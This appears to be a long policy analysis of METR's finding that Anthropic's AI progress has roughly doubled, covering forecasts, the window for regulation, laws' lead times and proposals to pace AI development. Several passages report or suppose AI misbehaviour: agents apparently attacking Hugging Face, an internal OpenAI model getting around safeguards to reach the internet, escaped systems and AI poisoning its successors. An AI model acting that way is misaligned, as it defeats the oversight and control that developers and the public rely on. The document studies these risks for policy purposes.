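METR had already criticised Anthropic's surveys in its May 2026 review of the company's February risk report. It objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. Six months later, METR thought such an acceleration was probably happening.

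METR also saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in, and Anthropic removed the details. The finding is some evidence against an imminent shortage of chips for experiments. It is much weaker evidence about a laboratory with thousands of times as many researchers and no new chips, because at Anthropic, mostly human researchers direct the work and the stock of chips is growing.

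### What the companies say about themselves

Anthropic also tracks how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning Claude does most of the work while people supervise. By the company's count, the share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figures depend partly on how well Claude can judge its own work.

Davidson's formulas from the Full Takeoff Model give a rough way to convert the share of tasks AI does into a research speedup. If AI had fully taken over 26% of the tasks, research would go between 1 ÷ 0.74 and 1 ÷ 0.74³ times as fast, or about 1.4 to 2.5 times. METR's estimate of 2 is inside that range. The comparison is loose, because work that Claude leads still needs supervision, and Claude also helps with the other 74%.

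In February 2026, about four months after the faster trend began, Claude was still leading almost none of the research. So either ordinary coding assistance was already enough to speed up progress, or something else started the acceleration and AI drove it later. METR's account is consistent with both.

Anthropic's safety policy ties a commitment to a doubling in the pace of AI progress, as Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company meets the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, believes the company has already met it.

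METR is more cautious about the date in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then. Brinsa reports that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

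The two baselines also differ. Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate of progress, whereas METR used the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic had progressed faster at some earlier stage, double METR's baseline would be less than double the policy's. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the weeks after METR's report, including where the company stands against the policy.

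METR's investigation covered only Anthropic. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. The news site Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern could save people a lot of time, but the announcement doesn't include an outside estimate of how much faster OpenAI's models are improving as a result.

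### Did Anthropic just catch up with OpenAI?

nostalgebraist objects to METR's explanation in a LessWrong thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. In Epoch AI's index of the best available models, progress clearly sped up in mid-to-late 2024, to about twice its earlier rate. Most of this speedup came from OpenAI, which had begun using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their rate of progress roughly doubled in late 2025.

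OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up about twofold once. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 for anyone to credit them with OpenAI's speed-up, so nostalgebraist argues that it would be odd to give them most of the credit for Anthropic's similar one a year later. Anthropic may simply have started large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI.

OpenAI's history also weakens the argument that a breakthrough can't explain a lasting acceleration. Progress at the frontier stayed faster long after 2024, which suggests that a change in training method can permanently raise the pace. If that happened at OpenAI, it could also have happened at Anthropic.

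Still, the objection doesn't rule out AI as a cause. METR also thinks other factors mattered in late 2025, and it saw data on algorithms and staffing that nostalgebraist couldn't. Reasoning training might have started the acceleration, and AI assistance might have kept it going as the early gains ran out. But METR's estimate that AI now accounts for 80% depends heavily on evidence the public can't see, so outsiders have less reason to trust it than the estimate of the pace.

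Another possibility is that scores jumped once, with no lasting change in the pace of progress, which may happen because Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than the earlier Opus models. Someone looking only at public models could argue for this, thezvi notes. The unreleased models make it harder to defend, because their scores kept rising quickly after Mythos. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress about 1.63 times as fast as before also fits well. This would be a smaller lasting acceleration than METR's main estimate.

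Measurements across the industry show less change. Epoch AI estimates that its frontier index has grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam judged OpenAI's results on real research tasks to be flat. He wrote before METR published its findings, and public rankings don't include the unreleased models that strengthen METR's case.

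We can't yet tell from time horizons whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR's older estimate was that they doubled every seven months, making them 3.3 times as long each year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports that a January 2026 update confirmed a much faster trend for models released from 2024 onwards. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts METR's current estimate of the doubling time since 2023 at 129 days, with a range of 104 to 158, or roughly a sevenfold increase each year.

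This faster trend began well before October 2025, around the time reasoning models arrived. It is also a steady exponential, so it provides little evidence about whether progress sped up again afterwards. METR has no time horizons for many newer models, and it considers values above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Metavert also reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate.

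### A doubled pace without an explosion

Even if METR is right about both the pace and its cause, it doesn't follow that progress will keep speeding up. A company that gives all its programmers a better tool may work twice as fast from then on, but go no faster until it finds another improvement. Ord's definition of recursive self-improvement in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* includes cases where AI merely multiplies the speed of progress, and cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

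Here are three invented futures, using round numbers close to Anthropic's. The paces are in index points per year.

| Possible future | Before October 2025 | October 2026 | October 2027 | October 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gains fade as ideas get harder to find | 15 | 30 | 25 | 21 |
| AI gives a lasting but one-time speed-up | 15 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Each speed-up leads to another | 15 | 30 | 60 | 120 |

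All three rows match up to October 2026, where METR's data end. Cotra's headline forecast, superintelligence within a year on a naive extrapolation, depends on the acceleration compounding, which happens only in the last row.

Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether AI adds to research effort fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of further progress. This is the same balance that r describes for full automation, except that people still do much of the work. Suppose the same research effort yields 20% less with each further 15 points of progress. AI then has to raise effective effort by 25% over those 15 points to keep the pace steady (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). If AI raises effort by 40%, the pace rises by 12%. If it raises effort by only 10%, the pace falls by 12%, even though AI is helping more than ever.

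Outside inputs complicate the picture further. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but compute was still growing, and Anthropic was still hiring. Imagine that new chips and better software each supplied half of the old pace, and that AI has tripled the half that comes from software:

½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2

The total pace has doubled, entirely because of AI. But if the company stopped adding chips, the pace would drop at once to 1.5 times the old pace, and it might drop further because experiments would lack new chips. Self-sustaining acceleration means progress keeps speeding up without such inputs, and nobody has observed that at Anthropic or anywhere else.

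Cunningham and colleagues (2026) concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. METR's result is compatible with this, since even weak feedback can double the pace of progress. But the result makes the question of feedback more urgent, because AI's contribution seems to be growing. METR saw evidence that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and it sees a significant risk that more capable models will speed up progress again. After METR's report, several forecasters moved their dates for full automation earlier.

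### What would tell the explanations apart?

The simplest test is to keep measuring. If Anthropic's pace stays at 30 points a year, its best model will gain 15 points in six months and 30 in a year. If the pace instead rises smoothly to 60 over the year, the gains will be about 18 and 43 points. The two forecasts differ by only 3 points after six months, and dprkay found gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between models that probably come from the same initial training. The difference could therefore be hard to see before the spring of 2027. It should be plain by the autumn if the benchmarks still contain tasks hard enough to separate the best models, but Anthropic's benchmarks are already running short of such tasks.

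Comparing companies would test nostalgebraist's explanation. OpenAI has had reasoning training since 2024 and now has strong coding agents too. If agents are the main cause of Anthropic's speed-up, OpenAI should speed up a second time. If it doesn't, a late start on reasoning training becomes a better explanation of Anthropic's speed-up. Epoch AI's frontier index, which has been rising by only 14 to 16 points a year, should also soon rise faster if Anthropic keeps improving by 29 points a year and releases its models.

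A laboratory could measure what better AI adds to research more directly with an experiment than with polls. It could give some randomly chosen projects its newest model and others the model from a year earlier, with equal staff and computing power, and compare how much each group improves training. To learn whether the feedback could sustain itself, the laboratory would also have to hold computing power fixed over several generations of AI and see whether each generation improved the software faster than the last.

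Some of this evidence may already exist in a report of about 100 pages that METR submitted to Anthropic, which includes estimates of algorithmic progress that the public version omits. If Anthropic's promised analysis contained those estimates, outsiders could check whether training methods have kept improving faster or whether the acceleration came mainly from one change in late 2025.

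## How long would the window for measures last?

METR's report may be the first evidence strong enough to act on. If so, the window for measures opened in November 2026. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress sped up around October 2025, but until November 2026 outsiders had little evidence of this beyond the company's own statements. If the speed-up was the start of something dangerous, about thirteen months in which people could have prepared had already passed.

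Some measures need less proof than others, so their windows open earlier. A laboratory can tighten the security of its model files on suspicion alone and lose little if the suspicion is wrong. A parliament that wants to restrict a large industry needs evidence that convinces a majority, including people who doubt the forecasts.

### What would close it?

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post on the blog thezvi, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes several dates that forecasters tend to treat as the same, including when AI has taken over AI research and people are no longer involved, the point of no return, and a visible takeover. The window for measures closes at the point of no return, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. A visible takeover might come much later, and in the meantime people could go on debating measures that had already stopped working.

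The first measures to fail would probably do so when people lost oversight of AI research. Chan and colleagues warn that without enough oversight, an AI with goals its developers didn't intend could "poison" the development of its successors. Inspectors who arrived afterwards would have to find the fault in research that no person had followed. Paul Christiano, who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board and OpenAI's safety committee, predicted in October that large parts of AI development would soon be "extremely hard" for people to follow, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). People would lose oversight gradually, and a laboratory could still regain it by pausing long enough for its staff to catch up.

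Licences, audits and shutdown orders all work through the developer, so they fail once copies are running somewhere the developer doesn't control. Chan and colleagues imagine escaped systems forming persistent networks that are hard to contain. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that people might take days to notice an escape. It lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. People did regain control in that case. Theft would have the same effect as escape, since a developer can't recall a stolen model.

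The window for agreements between governments closes at a different point. Countries of about equal strength each have something to gain from a bargain, but a country with a decisive lead can do without one. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals who saw this coming might threaten or attack first. The window could therefore close as soon as rivals expected a country to gain a decisive lead, before any country had one.

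Political change could also close the window, even if AI were far from superhuman at most things. Voters can normally correct a bad law at the next election, but they lose that chance if a leader uses AI to take control of the police, the army and the civil service.

These events could happen in any order, and each would rule out only some measures. A stockpile of protective masks would still be useful after a coup. A treaty could restrain two governments even if their researchers no longer understood their laboratories' work, though compliance would be harder to verify.

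### Which problems can wait for better AI?

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that leaving the hardest problems created by superhuman AI until it arrives won't always work, even though it might be better than people at solving them. The paper suggests that AI could drive a century of technological progress in just a few years. Even if that took ten years, a law that needed three years to take effect would arrive after thirty years' worth of progress at the ordinary pace.

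They expect this progress to bring "grand challenges", which are developments that force people to make important, hard-to-reverse decisions. Their examples include new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies, races for resources in space, and digital beings whose welfare may matter morally.

Some of these problems would arise too early for superhuman AI to help. A terrorist could use a merely competent AI to design a pathogen, and the people who have to stop it would have only the same generation of AI to help them.

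In other cases, the opportunity to solve a problem comes before the problem itself. Nobody can mine asteroids yet, and no government knows which country would get there first, so each has a reason to accept a treaty that divides them fairly. Once one country is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to sign, however good its AI's advice on treaties may be. Rules for digital minds could also become harder to agree on, because a company that already ran millions of them would lose a great deal of money if the law gave them rights.

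Many problems can wait, such as how a much richer society should spend its money or which theory of ageing is right. It is safe to postpone a problem if nothing irreversible happens before trustworthy AI is available, and if whoever is then in charge will want its advice. Preventing a coup fails the second condition, because the people in charge might be the ones who carried out the coup. Making AI trustworthy fails the first, at least in part, because people can't safely leave that job to a system they don't yet trust.

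### Estimates of its length

Published estimates are of how long stretches of AI progress would take, not how long the window itself would last. The table below has two entries from the AI Futures Project. One is its estimate of 1.5 years at full speed, and the other comes from the representative dates in its December 2025 model, as given by 一色 (2026) in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, a Japanese trade press column.

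| Estimate | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could readily automate all of them | 3 years (80% range: about 4 months to 20 years) |
| Davidson | AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks | Superintelligence | roughly 1 year |
| AI Futures Project, at full speed | Automated Coder | Top-expert-dominating AI | 1.5 years |
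| AI Futures Project, model of December 2025 | Automated Coder (May 2031) | Superintelligence (July 2034) | 3 years 2 months |
| Chan and colleagues, example | Full automation of AI research | AI progress ten times as fast | about 17 months |

Together, Davidson's two rows give about four years between AI that could do a fifth of cognitive work and superintelligence, although medians for separate periods don't add up exactly. The two AI Futures Project rows differ mainly because superintelligence is a much higher bar than matching top experts.

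The window can be longer or shorter than any of these. Suppose it opened with METR's report in November 2026, AI takes over all AI research at the end of 2027, and one company gains a decisive lead a year later. Inspectors who depend on human researchers to explain their work would have about 13 months, and diplomats would have about 25. If AI took over the research at the end of 2039 instead, the inspectors would have 13 years. The date of full automation therefore matters more to the inspectors than any length in the table.

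### Forecasts of the date

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved much earlier during 2026. In the spring, its Q1 update moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the project wrote that its timelines had become only slightly shorter. In November, after METR's report, Kokotajlo said an intelligence explosion would probably come in 2027. The change is larger than the difference in dates, because the November forecast is about automating all AI research and the earlier ones were only about coding.

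His colleague Eli Lifland gave an even shorter timeframe. He was very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months, according to Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects much slower progress. He and Kokotajlo discussed their disagreement in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast episode hosted by Patel (2026). In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, published far later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

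| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence, if nobody slows down | about a one-in-three chance within a year |
| Christiano | Loss of control over AI | nearer 10% than 1% within a year |
| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | An AI that can take over AI research | somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Erdil | A software-driven intelligence explosion | 10–20% within three years |
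| Erdil | Full automation | median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | median 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | median 2050 |

*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) gives the text of Christiano's three lectures in Toronto. He sees a "high risk" of AI takeover within three years and "meaningful risk" within 6 to 12 months, but thinks much of the risk lies further out. Short accounts can make this sound like a prediction of takeover within 6 to 12 months. BetaKit reports that on the second evening he gave the nearer period as 6 to 18 months. By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and nobody can effectively stop them.

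The two figures in the table come from Christiano's interview with Patel, quoted at length in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In September, according to Inc. Russia (2026), Christiano had put the chance of catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, so his one-year figure more than doubled in two months. His best-known estimate, even odds, applies only if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He stresses that no model or set of past cases can supply such a number, so all of these estimates are subjective.

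Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people who worry about AI takeover expect extreme risks in a few years, not a few months.

### Why do they disagree?

Erdil says he differs from Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly over whether better software alone could sustain the feedback. He accepts that AI researchers would use a fixed stock of chips and data more efficiently. But he doubts there is enough evidence that the gains would continue through many factors of ten, as ten years of progress in six months would require. This is the dispute over r and experimental computing, which the data don't settle.

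A second disagreement is about which kind of evidence to trust. Christiano was impressed by how well AI now does research in mathematics and computer science. According to BetaKit, he thinks mathematics advanced more in October 2026 than in the previous decade, and that machine learning could see similar progress. He concedes that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing, but companies are investing far more in automating it.

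Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looks instead at how people use AI at work within OpenAI and Google, and finds that it handles much shorter tasks there than benchmark trends imply. The length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success also grew far more slowly between June and October than those trends imply. Christiano's comparison is a good one if most AI research resembles a mathematics problem, with an answer that a computer can check, but Naam's data are the better guide if it resembles ordinary office work. AI research probably contains plenty of both, which leaves room for a large speed-up well before full automation.

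The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, before METR's investigation, and asked a harder question. It defined AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so AGI would be delayed if AI lagged in even one of them. An AI that had taken over all AI research might still fail this test. The panel's median chance of AGI before 2100 was 80%, with half of that, or roughly 40%, falling before 2050. But the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, so the late dates deserve less weight than the size of the panel might suggest.

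The window could be short even if AGI arrives late. Someone could expect AGI in 2050 and still expect only a year between full automation and superintelligence. A late date would, however, give people more time to prepare before the fast part began.

### How long do measures take?

Several laws on AI have already passed, so their lead times are known.

| Law | Adopted or signed | Takes effect | Wait |
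|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, first group of high-risk duties | June 2024 | December 2027 | 3 years 6 months |
| EU AI Act, second group of high-risk duties | June 2024 | August 2028 | 4 years 2 months |
| Illinois law on audits of AI developers | July 2026 | audits from 2028 | about 1 year 6 months |
| New York's RAISE Act on the safety of leading AI models | December 2025 | January 2027 | about 1 year |

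These waits don't include the time it took to write the laws. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than three years before the EU adopted it. ChatGPT appeared in between, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers can also postpone the start dates. The first group of high-risk duties was due to start in August 2026 and the second in August 2027, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved them to the dates in the table. The longer of the two delays, 16 months, is almost as long as the AI Futures Project's interval from Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI.

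Even reports on AI can be too slow to keep up with it. The first International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, appeared in January 2025. By October its leading authors had decided that one edition a year wasn't enough and began publishing shorter updates. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explains that the length of software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August.

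The Covid-19 vaccines are close to the best case for physical defences. Scientists published the genome of the virus in January 2020, and regulators in several countries had authorised vaccines by that December. At the end of 2021, most people in the poorest countries had still not received a first dose. Designing the vaccines took very little of this time. AI could shorten the design stage, but trials, factories and deliveries would still take most of a year or more.

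### What has to be ready beforehand?

A simple subtraction shows which measures can wait for the window to open:

time to spare = length of the window − lead time of the measure

If the window lasts 18 months, a law like New York's, which takes effect one year after it passes, leaves only six months for drafting and voting, and a law like Illinois's leaves no time at all. If rules take as long to apply as the EU's first high-risk duties, a legislature must adopt them two years before the window opens.

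A government can get around this by doing the slow part early and leaving only a quick decision for later. Covid-19 vaccines were developed quickly partly because researchers had spent years studying related viruses and how to make such vaccines. Chan and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI, with preparations made in advance and activated as evidence emerges. A legislature could pass a law now that requires yearly audits at first and monthly audits once AI progress passes a stated speed. By then the auditors would have the training, the access and the legal right to see what they need.

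According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development, by the time it reaches the doubling of AI progress named in its commitment. The weakness is that the company controls most of the data needed to tell when it has reached that level.

A trigger also has to allow for the time it takes to measure progress and put the measure in place. Suppose, as an invented example, that a safeguard must be running before AI progress is four times as fast as it used to be. Measuring the pace takes three months, and activating the safeguard takes six. If the pace doubles every year, it grows 1.7-fold in those nine months, so the trigger has to be

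4 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 2.4 times the old pace

If the pace doubles every six months, it grows 2.8-fold and the trigger drops to about 1.4. METR's best estimate for Anthropic is already about 2, so in this faster case the safeguard would be late even if someone activated it today.

The slow measures that any later response would depend on, such as reliable measurement, should therefore start first. Chan and colleagues want companies to report to governments and independent auditors how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, and what goes wrong when they use AI internally. At present, outsiders see only what companies allow them to see. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access, an arrangement that depends on company policy.

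Security against theft, protective equipment and spare capacity for making vaccines also take time to build, and they are useful even if the forecasts are wrong. The same is true of checks on orders of synthetic DNA, which can stop someone from buying the parts of a dangerous virus. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that the United States had a national policy for such screening by late November 2026.

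### Could warnings bring action forward?

Frightening events can make people respond faster than the argument for a short window assumes. On 29 September 2026, eleven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, six technology companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, though it is hard to say how much the attack contributed. Christiano calls the surge in mathematics "an extremely alarming warning shot". According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton called Christiano's forecast terrifying and planned to pass it on to a group of government leaders.

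So far, though, the fast responses have been weak. The White House accord is voluntary, and binding laws still take a year or more to take effect. A shocking incident might persuade a legislature to act within weeks, but lawmakers would do much better if they had a tested bill and trained auditors ready. Such an incident also might not come before the point of no return.

### Could AI speed up the measures too?

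Chan and colleagues point out that AI could accelerate safety research and help society adapt. If AI surpasses people in only a few fields at first, people will have very capable help while the systems still have serious weaknesses.

How much this shortens a law's lead time depends on which steps AI can take over. Suppose a law needs 6 months of drafting, 12 months of negotiation and 18 months for companies to comply. If AI cuts drafting to one month and compliance to six, but negotiation still takes 12, the total falls from 36 months to 19, still slightly longer than the 18-month window. Governments could also agree in advance to negotiate faster in an emergency, though this would leave less time for public debate.

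Safety research has a better chance of keeping pace, because laboratories can put new AI to work on it immediately. But the results are useful only if people can tell good safety work from work that only looks good. An AI that found a thousand flaws in a computer system could prove each one by demonstrating it, but would find it much harder to prove that its successor had no hidden aims. AI help is most dependable when people can check the answers, so it may be least dependable for controlling AI.

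### What if the alarm is false?

If Erdil or Naam is right, governments that act on the shortest forecasts will restrict useful technology needlessly. They may also write rules for systems that soon become obsolete. Officials who announce an emergency that never comes will find it harder to persuade people the next time. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, although he and Kokotajlo agree that the world needs a serious plan.

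Mowshowitz expects faster progress than Erdil does, but he makes a related point in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He argues that a plan isn't good if it assumes there will be time after 2027, or if it assumes everything will happen in 2027 and has no fallback.

The disagreement over probabilities matters less for cheap measures than for expensive ones. Imagine a measure that completely prevents some harm if an intelligence explosion comes within three years, and is wasted if it doesn't. It is worth taking if

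cost of the measure < chance of an explosion × harm prevented

If the chance is 15%, the middle of Erdil's range, the measure is worth up to 15% of the harm it would prevent. If it is 50%, the low end of Kokotajlo's view, the measure is worth up to 50%. Both should therefore support any measure that costs less than 15% of the harm it would prevent, which probably includes better reporting, trained auditors and stronger security. They could still reasonably disagree about measures that cost more, which may well include deliberately slowing AI development.

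## Can the window be lengthened?

A government whose measures would come too late could start earlier or try to lengthen the window. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, including by pausing their growth. If pacing added a year to an 18-month window, a law that took 19 months would be ready with 11 months to spare.

Amodei called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), where he argued that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he wants companies to use the time to improve their monitoring and containment, make models pursue the goals their developers intend, learn what happens inside models, and test them better. He thinks a slower pace would be worthwhile only if companies did this work.

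### How much safety does a delay buy?

Gan models the period from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI, which lasts 18 months at full speed. In the model, a laboratory divides its growing compute among customers, research on stronger models and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous.

Slower development doesn't by itself reduce the risk of building each stronger model, and it adds months of risk from running models that may already be dangerous. A delay therefore helps mainly through what safety researchers learn in the meantime.

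A regulator can make two promises about this period. The first, a risk ceiling, limits the chance per month that people irreversibly lose control of AI. The second, a development deadline, limits how many months any level of capability may be delayed, so that a rival doesn't take the lead. The AI Futures Project has suggested a ceiling of 1% a month per company. It also estimates that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

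Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces danger, so Gan chose a rate that fits the AI Futures Project's judgments. In his main example, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous for the ceiling if nobody had done any safety research. If every chip worked on safety, researchers could halve the danger every 2.9 months:

halvings needed = log₂ 57 ≈ 5.8

time needed = 5.8 × 2.9 months ≈ 17 months

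time allowed = 18 months at full speed + 12 months of delay = 30 months

lowest workable productivity = 17 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.57 of the assumed rate

If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no schedule would allow both promises to be kept. Even at 57%, safety research would need every chip for all 30 months, leaving none to develop the next model.

Gan's own schedule requires research to be somewhat more productive. Under it, the laboratory stops improving its models for up to a year and puts all its compute into safety. Its compute quadruples during that time, so it can then follow its original development path with an eighth of its chips instead of half.

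| | Full speed | Cautious schedule | Cheapest schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity needed, compared with the assumed rate | none | 0.69 | 1 |
| Time with all compute on safety | none | 12 months | 7.5 months |
| Compute for capability research afterwards | 50% | 12.5% | 21% |
| Compute for safety research afterwards | 5% | 87.5% | 40% |
| Compute for customers afterwards | 45% | none | 39% |
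| Value of services lost over five years | none | 13% | 4.1% |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | 8% | 8% |

The cautious schedule leaves customers with no service for 30 months, and probably no company or government would accept that. The cheapest schedule is more realistic, but it exceeds the ceiling if safety research is less productive than Gan assumes.

If a regulator can guarantee either a ceiling on danger or a predictable delay, but not both, the choice depends on how close the rivals are. At half the assumed productivity, a laboratory that respected the ceiling would fall 25 months behind its full-speed schedule, and at a quarter, 52 months. A rival could overtake it long before then. The regulator could instead fix how the laboratory divides its compute, which makes the delay predictable but leaves the danger uncertain. In Gan's example, if safety research achieved nothing, minimum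 shares of compute for safety and customers would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because they would only prolong the dangerous period. A ceiling is therefore better when rivals are far behind or accept the same limit, and fixed shares are better when rivals are close and safety research is known to work.

The effect of a pause also depends on when it starts. A year-long pause starting at the Automated Coder, with the research chips moved to safety research, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. By about month 17, even a short pause of this kind would increase the danger, because the current model would already be dangerous and there would be little development left to make safer. But if stronger models made safety research up to three times as productive, and half of the early knowledge became useless for later models, the best time to start would move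 to month nine. In both cases, a government has to act before the most dangerous systems exist.

The 75% figure is the AI Futures Project's judgment, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%. Gan shows that a lower figure makes a delay less valuable, though it doesn't change how productive safety research has to be. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 5%, no schedule could reduce it by more than five percentage points. A ceiling also requires someone to estimate the danger each month, and nobody has a reliable way to do that yet.

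### Which part of the feedback would each measure slow?

Chan and colleagues propose several ways to steer automated research. Some would slow the feedback directly, while others would show whether anyone needs to.

| Measure | Effect on the feedback | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on automated research | None directly | Common measures and figures that only companies have |
| Auditors inside companies | None, unless they can keep a model out of research | Full access and the power to refuse |
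| Limits on capability growth per period | Smaller improvements in the AI workforce | A reliable measure of capability |
| Pauses of specific research workloads | Less computing power for AI researchers | Data centres that can identify and stop the work |

The reports would include how a company divides its research spending among people, computing for experiments, and computing for AI researchers. Economists need these figures to estimate r, the returns to research effort. Existing reporting rules either don't properly cover AI that a company uses internally or don't specify which figures to report.

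Chan and colleagues compare embedded auditors to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that the companies aren't giving evaluators all of that access, because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that audits will change much if nobody has to act on the results.

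A limit on capability growth would require a better way to measure capability than anyone has. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up changed greatly with its assumptions about benchmarks, and a company and its regulator could likewise disagree widely about whether a new model had exceeded the limit.

Pausing specific workloads would take effect fastest, since AI systems doing research can't run without chips. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments, data-centre operators and AI companies prepare the procedures for a pause together. The operator would have to distinguish an AI agent improving a training method from one writing a customer's software. A pause might also stop safety research that happened to use the same chips.

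A waiting period would be easier to define. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that, after training a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait. Amodei also wants regulators to be able to stop the training or use of a model that lacks adequate safeguards.

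Research would continue with the older model during the wait, so how much the wait slows research depends on how much better the new model is. Suppose that software quality doubles every 4.5 months, as at the start of Chan and colleagues' example, and that the AI workforce grows in proportion. A laboratory using software from 60 days ago would then have about 26% less AI labour than with its newest software. If the doubling time had shortened to half a month, it would have only about a fifteenth as much. The wait would therefore slow research only a little at today's pace, but a great deal if progress were running away. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

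Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Even if each day of a longer wait still added 2.1 days of delay, gaining a year would take a wait of about 174 days, almost twice the longest that Amodei proposes. A regulator could extend the wait that far, but the rule as proposed would add about four months.

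### Did anyone slow down in 2026?

In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The company said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. It now wants common standards, so that companies that take longer to secure their systems don't fall behind those that rush.

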